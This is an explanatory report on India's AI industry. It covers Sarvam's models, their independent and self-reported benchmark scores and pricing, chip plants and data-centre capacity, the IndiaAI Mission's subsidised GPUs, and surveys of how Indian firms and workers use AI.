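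If India's AI producers were worth $300 billion in total, an illustrative figure, Sarvam and Krutrim together would make up 0.8 per cent, a share almost invisible on a bar chart. India would need about 20 more companies of Sarvam's size for the AI models layer to reach a tenth of the total.

HCLTech's investment also shows that the layers of India's AI industry are less separate than the chart suggests. The IT services company bought part of a model developer, and its market value now includes that stake, so the BIS method would count the stake twice.

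Investors value Sarvam at more than 300 times its annual revenue, and TCS at about two and a half times its own. Sarvam's revenue was 451 million rupees (about $4.5 million) in the year to March 2026, up from 15 million rupees the year before. A valuation so far above revenue is poor evidence of how many people use Sarvam's models or how good they are.

### An independent test and Sarvam's own

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and multi-step tasks into one score, the Intelligence Index. The company's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026) compares the two models with other open-weight models of similar size.

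| Model | Developer's country | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | United States | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | India | 12 |
| Sarvam M | India | 8 |

Sarvam improved a lot on its earlier model but still came last among its peers. Size does not explain the gap, because GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model with about 30 billion parameters, scored 30.

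Sarvam-105B did better than GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on agentic tasks, but it scored only 1.5 per cent on a hard test of command-line coding, against 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air. It scored −60 on a knowledge test that deducts points for wrong answers, because it usually guessed when it should have declined to answer.

Sarvam's own results look much better. Its launch post shows Sarvam-105B beating GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 14 tests, although the independent index puts GLM-4.5-Air five points ahead. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Five of Sarvam's 14 are in mathematics, where its model is strong, and none penalises guessing the way the knowledge test does. Where the tests are similar, both sets of results show Sarvam-105B beating GLM-4.5-Air on agentic tasks and losing to it on demanding software work (45.0 against 57.6 in Sarvam's figures).

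The agentic results matter more than the overall score for an Indian bank that wants an assistant to look up accounts and book appointments. A software company choosing a coding model would have good reason to consider other models.

Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counts models on sale instead of testing them. In August, two of the 257 had been built in India, presumably the two from Sarvam. The headline also calls Indian AI the weakest, which roughly matches the April scores. But the count leaves out download-only models, so it is a better measure of India's presence in the market than of how many models Indian developers have trained.

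### Tests in Indian languages

Sarvam's strongest claim is about Indian languages. It started with 110 English prompts, 50 of them general conversation and 20 each on science and engineering, mathematics, and coding. It had them translated into 22 Indian languages and wrote each translation in both the language's own script and the Latin letters many Indians use when typing on their phones, for a total of 4,840 prompts.

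For each prompt, Google's Gemini 3 compared an answer from a Sarvam model with one from another model. It judged fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam supplied English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help it assess usefulness. Sarvam-105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons overall, and 84 per cent in science, mathematics and coding.

This is fairly good evidence that the model writes Indian languages well, especially since Sarvam has published the prompts for others to check. It is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because a fluent reply in the right script can beat a more accurate one that switches to English. Sarvam-30B won 87 per cent of its comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, slightly more than the larger model, although it does worse on most of Sarvam's other tests in those subjects. The two may have been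 compared with different models, but the result also suggests that language counted for more than reasoning.

The prompts were also originally in English, so few of them are likely to depend on Indian law, history or customs. Independent researchers have written tests that do. MILU, described by Jain and Thakur, covers 42 subjects in 11 Indian languages and takes questions from regional and state examinations. Another, IndicGenBench, tests summaries, translations and answers in 29 languages. Scores on tests like these, run by someone other than Sarvam, would be more convincing than a higher win rate on Sarvam's own prompts.

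Language also affects cost. Developers pay by the token, and models designed mainly for English often break Indian words into many tokens. At the same price per token, a model that needs six tokens for an Odia word costs three times as much for that word as a model that needs two. Sarvam designed its system for splitting words to handle all 22 languages, and reports large savings for Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

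### The November model and its price

On 22 November Sarvam released new weights for the model as Sarvam-105B-1711. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that co-founder Pratyush Kumar called it one of the best models in the "Flash-Lite class". The term refers to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes as a fast, cost-efficient model for high-volume work such as translation and classification. Kumar was thus comparing Sarvam's model with one of Google's cheap models, not its most capable ones.

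The new model averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Kanchwala reports these averages in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, citing a post on X by a user called Pratham. The underlying results are from Sarvam's internal testing. The new model's average is plausible because Artificial Analysis had already found the older model strong on this kind of task, but it is little evidence of how well the new model codes or recalls facts. Artificial Analysis has not published a score for Sarvam-105B on the current version of its index, which uses harder tests than the April version.

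Sarvam AI's product page, *Sarvam-105B*, lists prices of 10 rupees per million input tokens and 25 rupees per million output tokens. Cached input, which the model has recently processed and stored, costs 0.25 rupees per million tokens. The conversions below assume 100 rupees to the dollar, which is close to the actual rate.

| Mix of tokens | Rupees per million | US cents per million |
|---|---|---|
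| Output only | 25 | 25 |
| Three input tokens for each output token | 13.75 | 14 |
| 70% cached input, 20% new input, 10% output | 4.7 | 5 |

These mixes probably explain why published dollar prices for the same model differ so much. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* uses the last mix and lists $0.04. Pratham's post converts the output price of 25 rupees to $0.15, which is too low for output alone but fits the second row. The post's $0.85 for Flash-Lite is probably a similar average. If so, Sarvam's model does cost less than a fifth as much as Flash-Lite.

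A customer service conversation with 20,000 new input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost 0.25 rupees, so a company could afford to answer millions of routine calls.

But the low price may not last. Sarvam offered free access in April, charged $0.80 per million tokens in July for a mix of input and output, and describes its present rates as introductory until the end of 2026. It has also made the model cheaper to run, and a compressed version fits on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory. It is impossible to tell from the price alone how much of the cut comes from better engineering and how much from investors' money.

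Cheap and open models can be very useful and still earn their developer little. A hospital could run Sarvam-105B on its own hardware without paying Sarvam, because the model's Apache 2.0 licence allows free commercial use.

Downloads are a poor measure of this kind of use. The government's model library had recorded 764 downloads of Sarvam-105B by December, according to AIKosh's *sarvam-105b* (2026). Soket AI's EKA-1 had none there. Sarvam-105B is also on Hugging Face, where most developers look for open models, and many customers use it through Sarvam's own service without downloading anything.

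Sarvam's figures for its products are more impressive. The company says it handles over two million conversations a day, provides voice services in 10 languages for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and is supplying an insurer that has 80 million customers, though those customers may never speak to the system. Foreign competitors earn far more from the public. Dhruvaraj cites estimates that Indians spent 1.13 billion rupees on ChatGPT between April and June 2026, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous financial year.

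### Chinese models on Sarvam's platform

On 16 November, six days before it released the new weights, Sarvam launched Token Factory, which lets developers run AI models on computers in India and pay by the token. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that six of the eight models were Chinese, from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and one was Sarvam's own. The next day, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned against depending on foreign models.

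Critics online accused Sarvam of abandoning its purpose. The company had become the best-known advocate of Indian AI independence and had trained its main model on subsidised computers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, consider it legitimate to question Sarvam, because a company that takes public support should answer for the technology it was expected to develop. They put more of the blame on the government, which in their view has backed a few chosen companies without building an industry around them.

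Kumar and Raghavan replied that private investors had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory. Kumar said the state had helped by subsidising a 40 per cent discount on GPUs for about 20 start-ups, with the subsidy going to the cloud providers and not directly to Sarvam. Sarvam used its share to train the original 105B model and then released the weights.

If that is right, Bordoloi, who otherwise defends the company, is wrong that public money is subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. Sarvam also delivered the open model that the state had supported. The subsidy may still have helped indirectly, because a start-up with a working model and government backing can raise private money more easily.

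The founders also argue that Token Factory keeps Indian data in India. This argument has merit because an open-weight model runs wherever someone installs it. If a law firm in Delhi sends a contract to DeepSeek's model on Token Factory, the text goes to Sarvam's servers, and DeepSeek never receives it. Local hosting does not remove political bias or security flaws that the model acquired in training, and it does not make India independent. DeepSeek cannot take back weights that Sarvam already has, but it could decide not to release the next version.

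Their commercial argument is that selling tokens helps pay for training new models. Sarvam already processes more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its income from these tokens is not public, but at 4.7 rupees per million, the price in the last row of the price table, they would bring in about 770 million rupees a year before the cost of running the chips. That would be 1.7 times Sarvam's total revenue in the year to March 2026.

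Sarvam had already launched a platform in July for hosting other developers' open-weight models, with much less controversy. The November launch may have caused more anger because the list of models made it obvious how few were Indian.

Sarvam, India's most valuable specialist in AI models, could be classified as infrastructure in the BIS data if hosting becomes its main source of income, as Krutrim may already have been. The classification prompt lists paid access to a model under AI models but cloud hosting under infrastructure.

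### The trillion-parameter model

Sarvam is also training a much larger model from scratch, with more than a trillion parameters. According to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, Kumar announced it at the company's developer conference in July and said it would arrive within six months. That would be by the end of January 2027. Sarvam wants the model to compete with leading foreign models in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research.

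Sarvam had not released the model by the start of December and still described Sarvam-105B as its flagship. The new model would have about ten times as many parameters, but the April results are a reason not to predict its quality from its size. Coding will be a particularly hard test because it was one of the older model's weakest areas. Sarvam's valuation may rise before anyone can test the new model, since investors can buy shares based on the plan alone.

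## Inventories of chips and data centres in India

Sarvam trained its main models in Indian data centres on chips designed by an American company, which the BIS paper counts towards the American total. An inventory of chips and data centres in India covers all those located there, whoever owns them, so it can look quite different from a list of Indian companies. It also has to treat chips and data centres as separate layers, because the paper's compute layer means companies that make hardware, while data centres fall under cloud and related infrastructure.

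India makes little AI hardware. It has about 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, with far more announced than built. The government offers a pool of more than 45,000 GPUs at low prices.

### Chip plants and server makers

Five chip plants in India had started commercial production by September 2026, and all five package and test chips. A fabrication plant, or fab, makes circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A packaging plant cuts finished wafers into chips, then wires, encases and tests each one. India's first large commercial fab is two years away.

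The government has approved 12 projects, with a total investment of 1.64 trillion rupees (about $16 billion). Nine are packaging plants, according to *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, an announcement on the prime minister's website (PMINDIA). The others are a silicon fab, a fab for silicon carbide (a material used in power electronics) and a factory for micro-LED displays. *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (Kumar, 2026) names the five plants that are running, and *India's semiconductor push* (Firoz, 2026) lists the foreign partners of several projects.

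| Plant | Owner and partners | Product or work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Gujarat | Micron (United States) | Packages and tests memory chips | Running |
| Kaynes, Gujarat | Kaynes (India) | Packages chips | Running |
| CG Semi, Gujarat | CG Power (India), Renesas (Japan), Stars Microelectronics (Thailand) | Packages chips | Running |
| CDIL, Punjab | CDIL (India) | Packages and tests chips | Running |
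| Suchi Semicon, Gujarat | Suchi Semicon (India) | Packages simple components | Running |
| Tata, Assam | Tata (India) | Packages and tests chips | Planned |
| HCL–Foxconn, Uttar Pradesh | HCL (India), Foxconn (Taiwan) | Display-driver chips | Planned |
| Tata, Dholera in Gujarat | Tata, with Powerchip (Taiwan) | Fabricates chips | First wafer expected in 2028 |

Chip counts are a poor guide to the size of these plants. CG Semi's $870 million plant will package 200 million chips a year at first (Stan, 2026, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*). Suchi plans to make about five times as many, according to PMINDIA, but its products are discrete semiconductors, which include single transistors and diodes that may sell for a few cents each.

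Micron's plant is the most closely tied to AI, because AI servers need a lot of memory. The company plans to assemble and test hundreds of millions of memory chips there in 2027 and employs more than 7,000 people in India, according to *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand* (Kumar, 2026). But Micron is American, so the plant doesn't add to India's total in the BIS ranking.

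Tata designed the Dholera fab to process up to 50,000 wafers a month (Pereira, 2025, *India’s first Aatmanirbhar Chip Fab*). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expects the first wafer in 2028 (Hindustan Times, 2026, *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028*). The fab will reportedly start with 90-nanometre technology, which is decades old, instead of the 28-nanometre technology Tata had promised (Hsiao, 2026, *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*). A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, with a 4-nanometre process, so the Dholera fab will not be able to make chips of that kind even if it opens on time.

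The approved plants mostly serve the markets for cars, household appliances and power supplies, which use older chips in large quantities. In July the government approved a second semiconductor programme, which will also support chip design, machinery and materials. It is worth 1.275 trillion rupees, up from 760 billion for the first. An Indian GPU is still a long way off. The government was still finalising a roadmap for one in November, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

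Servers are a nearer opportunity because companies can assemble them from imported chips. Netweb Technologies, a listed company near Delhi, used Nvidia GPUs to build AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer in Pune. Netweb was worth more than $500 million in 2025, so it may be one of the few Indian companies in the compute layer. The Chinese company Lenovo announced in 2024 that it would make 50,000 AI servers a year in Puducherry, but these would not raise India's total either.

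Business Standard's description of India's presence in compute as "thin" therefore applies to factories as well as valuations. At least three of the five plants started commercial production after 2025, the year of the BIS figures, but India's presence is still thin. The plants' Indian owners would add to the compute layer only if Rishabh and Shreeti counted them as AI producers, but CG Power, for example, mainly sells motors and other electrical equipment.

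### Data centres in operation

Data-centre capacity is normally given in megawatts (MW), the electrical power a site can supply to its equipment. The figure does not show how much computing the site does, because a megawatt can run old storage servers or the newest GPUs.

India had about 1,575 MW of data centre capacity in August 2026, up from 375 MW in 2020, according to *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a briefing from PIB, the government's press office. Private estimates are mostly higher. Three come from property companies: JLL's is in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026), Cushman & Wakefield's is in Prokerala's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026), and Savills's is in Indian Infrastructure's *India’s data centre capacity additions grow 59 per cent in H1 2026* (2026). The highest estimate is from the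 energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026).

| Estimate | Operating capacity | Added in January–June 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 1,575 MW (August 2026) | Not given | Nearly 8,000 MW by 2030 |
| JLL | 1,600 MW (June 2026) | 85 MW | 6,000 MW by 2029 |
| Cushman & Wakefield | 1,789 MW (June 2026) | 178 MW | About 5,650 MW by 2030 |
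| Savills | 1,800 MW (June 2026) | 258 MW | More than 7,000 MW by 2030 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2,200 MW (2025) | Not given | 12,000 MW by 2030 |

The estimates of capacity added in the same six months differ by a factor of three, more than the estimates of total capacity do. Some of the difference must come from definitions. For example, Cushman & Wakefield covers only the seven largest markets, and a count may or may not include a bank's own server rooms or the power used for cooling.

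Official figures can also be out of date when the government publishes them. In February 2026, PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) put India's data centre capacity at 960 MW. An increase from 960 MW to 1,575 MW by August would be more than twice the largest estimate of what companies built in the first half of the year. The 960 MW figure was almost certainly old, since a minister told parliament in March that India had reached about 1,500 MW by 2025.

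India had about 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity in March 2025. ICRA's *Data Centres* (2025), a report by an Indian credit-rating agency, estimated world capacity at 42,000 MW, half of it in the United States. By these figures, the United States had about 17 times India's capacity.

Much of the Indian capacity runs websites, payments and ordinary business software. Wood Mackenzie found that 275 MW, an eighth of its total, was dedicated to AI in 2025. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, put India's share of the world's AI computing power below 5 per cent and the combined share of the United States and China above 70 per cent.

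### Announced projects

The largest announcements are far bigger than anything Indian companies run today. Yotta, part of the Hiranandani Group, has a single building in Navi Mumbai with 72 MW for its servers, which Jain describes as the largest of its kind in Asia. Another Indian operator, CtrlS, has 250 MW across 19 sites.

Google plans a 1,000 MW AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, for 1.25 trillion rupees. Its capacity would be more than three-fifths of the government's figure for current capacity. Microsoft has committed 1.5 trillion rupees to data centres and AI training, and Amazon 2.9 trillion rupees by 2030 to cloud infrastructure and "AI-driven digitization". PIB lists all three commitments but gives a capacity only for Google's. Amazon's total includes spending on things other than data centres.

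Two of India's largest conglomerates are involved too. The Adani group is Google's partner in Visakhapatnam through AdaniConneX, a joint venture with the American company EdgeConneX. Reliance's joint venture, Digital Connexion, announced a further 1,000 MW of data centre capacity in the same city in November 2025.

Roughly $70 billion of investment is under way, and companies have announced another $90 billion, according to an official factsheet covered in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). The share meant for AI is unclear. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, finds that about 95 per cent of announced investment is for large AI campuses, as Energetica India reports. The property company CBRE ties only a little over 15 per cent of commitments since 2021 to AI demand, according to Prokerala's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity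 in H2* (2026). The estimates may differ because CBRE's total includes commitments from before the AI boom, and because one company may count a campus as cloud computing when another counts it as AI.

Even the less ambitious forecasts require much faster construction. Savills gives the highest estimate of the capacity India added in early 2026, 258 MW. If India added that much every six months, it would have about 4,100 MW at the end of 2030. Savills forecasts more than 7,000 MW. Construction could well speed up once work on the large campuses is under way, but the campuses also need power connections. BloombergNEF warns that India has built transmission lines too slowly in the past, which delayed some new power stations.

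Counts of projects can also be hard to interpret, because ten small sites count ten times as much as Google's hub. Voltgrid News' *India Data Center Pipeline Rises 14.3% to 80 Facilities, Mumbai 42.5%* (2026) reports that the property company Knight Frank found 80 planned facilities, 27 of them above 100 MW, but gave no total capacity.

### What India gains from a foreign-owned data centre

Suppose Google finishes its hub in Visakhapatnam and the market value of its parent company, Alphabet, rises by $30 billion as a result. The BIS method would add $30 billion to the American total and nothing to India's, because Alphabet has its headquarters in the United States. If an Adani company owned some of the buildings, its share would count for India only if the BIS paper classified that company as an AI producer.

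India would still sell the hub a lot of electricity. A 1,000 MW site running at 70 per cent of capacity uses about 6.1 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the 11 terawatt-hours that BloombergNEF estimates all Indian data centres used in 2025. At an illustrative price of 7 rupees per kilowatt-hour, Indian power companies would receive around 43 billion rupees (about $430 million) a year for that electricity.

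Construction companies and their workers would earn money for a few years. The finished site would need technicians, electricians and guards, but data centres employ few people relative to their cost. Much of the investment would also leave the country immediately, because the chips, usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre, come from abroad.

India's tax revenue from the hub is less certain. The 2026–27 budget exempted foreign companies from tax until 2047 on cloud services they sell to global clients from data centres in India, according to CRN Asia's *India’s data centre capacity crosses 1.5 GW as metro hubs drive growth*. If most of the hub's customers were abroad, India would give up much of the tax it might otherwise collect, although some projects might not have come without the exemption.

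Indian customers also benefit from having the computers nearby, because replies arrive slightly faster and companies can use a foreign cloud service without sending data overseas. This last point matters particularly to payment companies, which the Reserve Bank of India requires to store payment data in the country. But local hosting would not make India independent, as with the Chinese models on Sarvam's platform.

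### The IndiaAI Mission's GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (103.7 billion) over five years. It offers researchers, start-ups and public bodies cheap time on GPUs, most of which private companies buy and own. The companies bid to supply GPUs at a given hourly price, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users. The suppliers include Jio Platforms (part of Reliance), Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks.

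The Mission's original target was 10,000 GPUs. It had more than 34,000 by May 2025 and 38,231 in March 2026, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*. Officials quoted this last figure as roughly 38,000 early in the year. PIB reports that the total was above 45,000 by June. In October the government was preparing to add another 10,000.

Suppliers' average price was about 115 rupees per GPU-hour after the first three rounds of bidding, and about 140 rupees for an Nvidia H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government can pay up to 40 per cent of the cost. Renting 64 H100s for 30 days (46,080 GPU-hours) would cost a start-up about 6.5 million rupees without a subsidy and 3.9 million (about $39,000) with the full subsidy.

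The average subsidised price is 65 rupees an hour, roughly a third of the global average, according to *India's Data Centre Capacity Soars 4x to 1,500 MW, Fueling AI Boom*. The size of the discount depends on which international price is used for comparison. PIB puts global prices at more than 200 rupees, while the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) cites 325 to 363 rupees from international cloud companies for an A100, an older Nvidia chip.

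A senior researcher who pays the full price can get up to 50 GPUs automatically, if they are available. Anyone who wants a subsidy or a larger allocation has to apply to a committee, which considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience. By November 2025 the Mission had 194 users, according to figures from the Centre for Society and Policy. These included 62 researchers and academic institutions, 55 start-ups or small companies and 42 government bodies, and most of the rest were students. Together they had 22,754 GPUs, about two-thirds of the number available in May. The Mission does not publish the number of GPUs each group received alongside these figures, so the 62 academic users may have far fewer than a few companies training large models.

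### How much of the public capacity is in use

Weak demand now seems to be the Mission's main problem. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. The government is likely to encourage suppliers to rent their GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices. It has promised suppliers in the latest round that it will buy five years' worth of GPU time. Buying every hour on 10,000 GPUs for those five years, at the average price of 115 rupees an hour, would cost about 50 billion rupees before users paid their part. That is nearly half of the Mission's budget.

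The official usage figures fit this account but are hard to reconcile with each other. In August a minister told parliament that the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The 45,000 GPUs could provide that in less than nine days. Yet by November 2025 the Mission had committed almost 4.4 billion rupees in subsidies, enough for about 73 million hours at 60 rupees an hour, the full subsidy on a high-end GPU. The August figure may leave out the large allocations to model developers, so it does not prove that the GPUs are almost idle.

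By early 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, more than four times as many as the Mission had in June 2026. American companies have built larger sites since. The GPUs in Memphis are connected so that they can train one model together. The Mission's GPUs are divided among about 15 suppliers, so an Indian developer can use only a small part of them for a single training run.

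### Unequal chips and missing ones

Each chip also adds one to the total of 45,000, however powerful it is. In the first round, the government accepted 18,693 GPUs, of which 12,896 were H100s and 1,480 were the more powerful H200s. Others are much weaker. In an official's example in Business Standard, AMD's MI300X costs 168 rupees an hour and Intel's Gaudi 2 costs 57, so bidders may value one MI300X as highly as three Gaudi 2s.

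Measuring capacity in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations a second, avoids this problem, but the figure depends on precision, because a chip does many more calculations a second when each is less precise. AIRAWAT, combined with an older machine, reaches 410 petaflops at the low precision that AI can use and about 8.5 at the high precision that scientific simulations need.

India's National Supercomputing Mission has 40 supercomputers totalling 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The government has ordered one AI system for Delhi with about 1,100 petaflops. The two figures almost certainly refer to different levels of precision, so the new system may not be 16 times as powerful as the 40 supercomputers together, as the figures suggest.

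Nobody has published a full count of the GPUs in India. The Centre for Society and Policy notes that private cloud companies do not always disclose their capacity, and the Mission's total leaves out the GPUs that Microsoft, Amazon and Google run for their own customers. Electricity gives a rough idea of the scale. An H100 needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 45,000 of them would use about 63 MW. Wood Mackenzie's figure for AI capacity in 2025, 275 MW, would be enough for nearly 200,000 H100s. If both figures are about right, most of the capacity for AI chips in India is outside the public programme, and some of it belongs to companies whose value the BIS paper credits to the United States.

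## Surveys of AI use and the dispute over building models

Only 23.4 per cent of Indian firms use AI, compared with 42.7 per cent of American firms, according to World Bank figures that Basu reported in October 2026. In India, 3.5 per cent of firms pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1 per cent in the United States. The low value of India's own model developers would matter less if enough Indian businesses gained from foreign AI models.

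Some economists and company founders want India to concentrate on using and adapting existing models, while others think it must also build its own.

### The World Bank's survey of firms

The Bank released the figures with its report *India and Artificial Intelligence: Seizing the Development Opportunity*, described in Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026). The Indian figures almost certainly come from telephone interviews with 1,355 firms in March and April 2026. The Bank hired the research company NielsenIQ to conduct the interviews in English, Hindi, Assamese and four South Indian languages (World Bank, 2026).

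NielsenIQ called back some of the 10,479 firms in a larger survey. All were registered and had at least five employees, in industries such as manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hospitality, information technology and professional services. The survey did not cover farms, banks, schools, hospitals or the tiny unregistered businesses that make up most Indian businesses. Banks probably use AI more than the average firm, but there are far more tiny businesses, so the share of all Indian businesses that use AI is probably well below 23.4 per cent.

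The interviewers asked about firms' use of AI and other technology, its role in their operations, jobs, obstacles, expectations and government policy. The Bank weighted the answers to represent all firms of this kind. In a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for the share using AI and 1 point for the share paying for it. Weighting makes both margins wider, but the gaps with the United States are much too large to be due to chance. Results for paying firms in a single state or industry would be unreliable, because 3.5 per cent of 1,355 is only about 47 firms.

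About 15 per cent of Indian firms that use AI pay for it, compared with 54 per cent of American ones, assuming every firm that pays also counts as a user. A free chatbot is good enough for drafting letters or translating a brochure, so firms can benefit without paying. Connecting a model to a company's own stock records or customer files usually costs money, and few Indian firms seem to have done this.

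The Bank's AI Adoption Index supports this reading. It takes account of purchases of AI software, advanced applications and the use of AI in core business functions. India scores 0.27 and the United States 0.85. These scores are not shares of firms, since 0.85 is about twice the share of American firms that use AI at all. The American score is about three times India's, a wider gap than for AI use of any kind (1.8 times) but narrower than for paid use (6.6 times).

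Other researchers have found much higher use in the United States. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues found that roughly 70 per cent of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia had adopted AI. They asked the same questions in all four countries but did not include India. Comparing their 70 per cent with the World Bank's 23.4 per cent would make India look further behind than the Bank's own comparison does.

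### Why another survey found 92 per cent

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found in 2025 that 92 per cent of Indian workers used AI regularly in their jobs. This was the highest rate in its survey, compared with 64 per cent in the United States and 51 per cent in Japan, according to Nation Thailand's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* (2026).

BCG asked individuals about their own habits, while the World Bank asked about firms. BCG surveyed more than 10,600 leaders, managers and frontline employees in 11 countries and regions, an average of a little under 1,000 in each.

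BCG's Indian respondents cannot represent the whole Indian workforce. India has roughly 600 million workers, more than 40 per cent of them in farming. If 92 per cent of all workers used AI regularly, that would be about 550 million people. Yet according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, just over half a billion people worldwide had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The respondents must have come mostly from offices and other workplaces where people use computers.

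Even with perfect samples, a survey of firms and a survey of workers could give very different results. Suppose a town has four workshops with five employees each, none of whom uses AI, and one software company with 1,000 employees, all of whom do. Only 20 per cent of the firms use AI, but 98 per cent of the workers do.

Survey results also depend on wording. The accounting firm EY surveyed employees in 2025 and found that 62 per cent of those in India used generative AI frequently, 30 points below BCG's figure. People Matters' *62% of Indian employees use GenAI regularly as workplace adoption surges* gives EY's sample as 15,000 employees and 1,500 employers in 29 countries. BCG's figure covers AI in general, not just generative AI, and people can differ over what "regularly" means.

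Surveys of firms also give different results. The Confederation of Indian Industry and the Indian School of Business found that 65.8 per cent of the small and medium-sized firms they surveyed used AI tools, almost three times the World Bank's figure. Their sample may have included more firms with an interest in technology. Only 21 per cent of the firms used customised software or enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which keep orders, stock and accounts in one place, according to Business Standard's *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software* (2026). Without such a system, a manufacturer can use a chatbot to write a payment reminder but can't easily use it to check which customers owe money.

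In a survey of people at larger companies by the consultancy Deloitte, nearly 40 per cent of Indian respondents reported significant or full use of AI, compared with 28 per cent across all 15 markets surveyed. However, India ranked near the bottom for deep technical expertise in newer kinds of AI, according to Business Today's *India is racing ahead in AI adoption but falling behind* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | India | Comparison |
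|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2026 | Registered firms with five or more employees | Any use of AI | 23.4% | US 42.7% |
| World Bank, 2026 | The same firms | Paying for AI | 3.5% | US 23.1% |
| Confederation of Indian Industry and Indian School of Business, 2026 | Small and medium-sized firms | Use of AI tools | 65.8% | None |
| Deloitte, 2026 | People at larger companies | Significant or full use | Nearly 40% | 28% across 15 markets |
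| EY, 2025 | Employees | Frequent use of generative AI | 62% | None |
| BCG, 2025 | Leaders, managers and frontline employees | Regular use at work | 92% | US 64% |

The World Bank's survey is the best guide to ordinary Indian companies because it began with a random sample of registered firms and weighted the answers. The BCG and EY surveys are more informative about office workers, who seem at least as keen on AI in India as elsewhere. Many of them may use it on their own initiative, which would help explain why so few firms pay for it.

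### What wider use could add

The World Bank estimates that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in India's labour productivity, or output per worker, over the next decade. The gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and on what else they invest in, according to webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). After ten years, output per worker would be between 1 and 8 per cent higher than without AI, which is worth $40 billion to $320 billion a year in an economy of about $4 trillion.

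The upper end looks difficult to reach. The Bank estimates that 14 per cent of Indian workers have jobs that AI can complement. To raise the national average by 8 per cent on their own, those workers would have to become 57 per cent more productive if they now produce the average, or 29 per cent more productive if they produce twice the average. The rest of the economy would probably need to gain too, for example through automation or better public services. To reach the lower end, the same workers would need to become only 4 to 7 per cent more productive.

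Yotzov and colleagues found that AI has had only small effects on productivity and employment so far in richer countries, even though 70 per cent of firms there use it. In its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank expects much smaller productivity gains in developing economies than in advanced ones if current patterns of use continue.

The consultancy PwC is more optimistic. It expects AI to add $550 billion to $607 billion to India's economy by 2035, about 6 per cent of GDP, with more than two-thirds coming from manufacturing and agriculture. Much of the gain would depend on uses such as predicting when machines will break down and managing irrigation, which need sensors and equipment as well as a model.

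Some gains already come through foreign companies. Their technology and business services offices in India, called global capability centres, employed 2.36 million people in 2025, up from 1.9 million a year earlier. Basu warns that the figure covers all their professional staff, not only those in AI jobs.

### Using and adapting before building

Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, divides AI development into three stages: adopting existing applications, adapting open-source AI to local conditions, and developing frontier models (the most advanced ones) from scratch. Belinga told the news agency ANI that India should first spread AI to many more firms and workers. He said it should invest in frontier work only where it has a comparative advantage, because such work is expensive and the country has other development needs.

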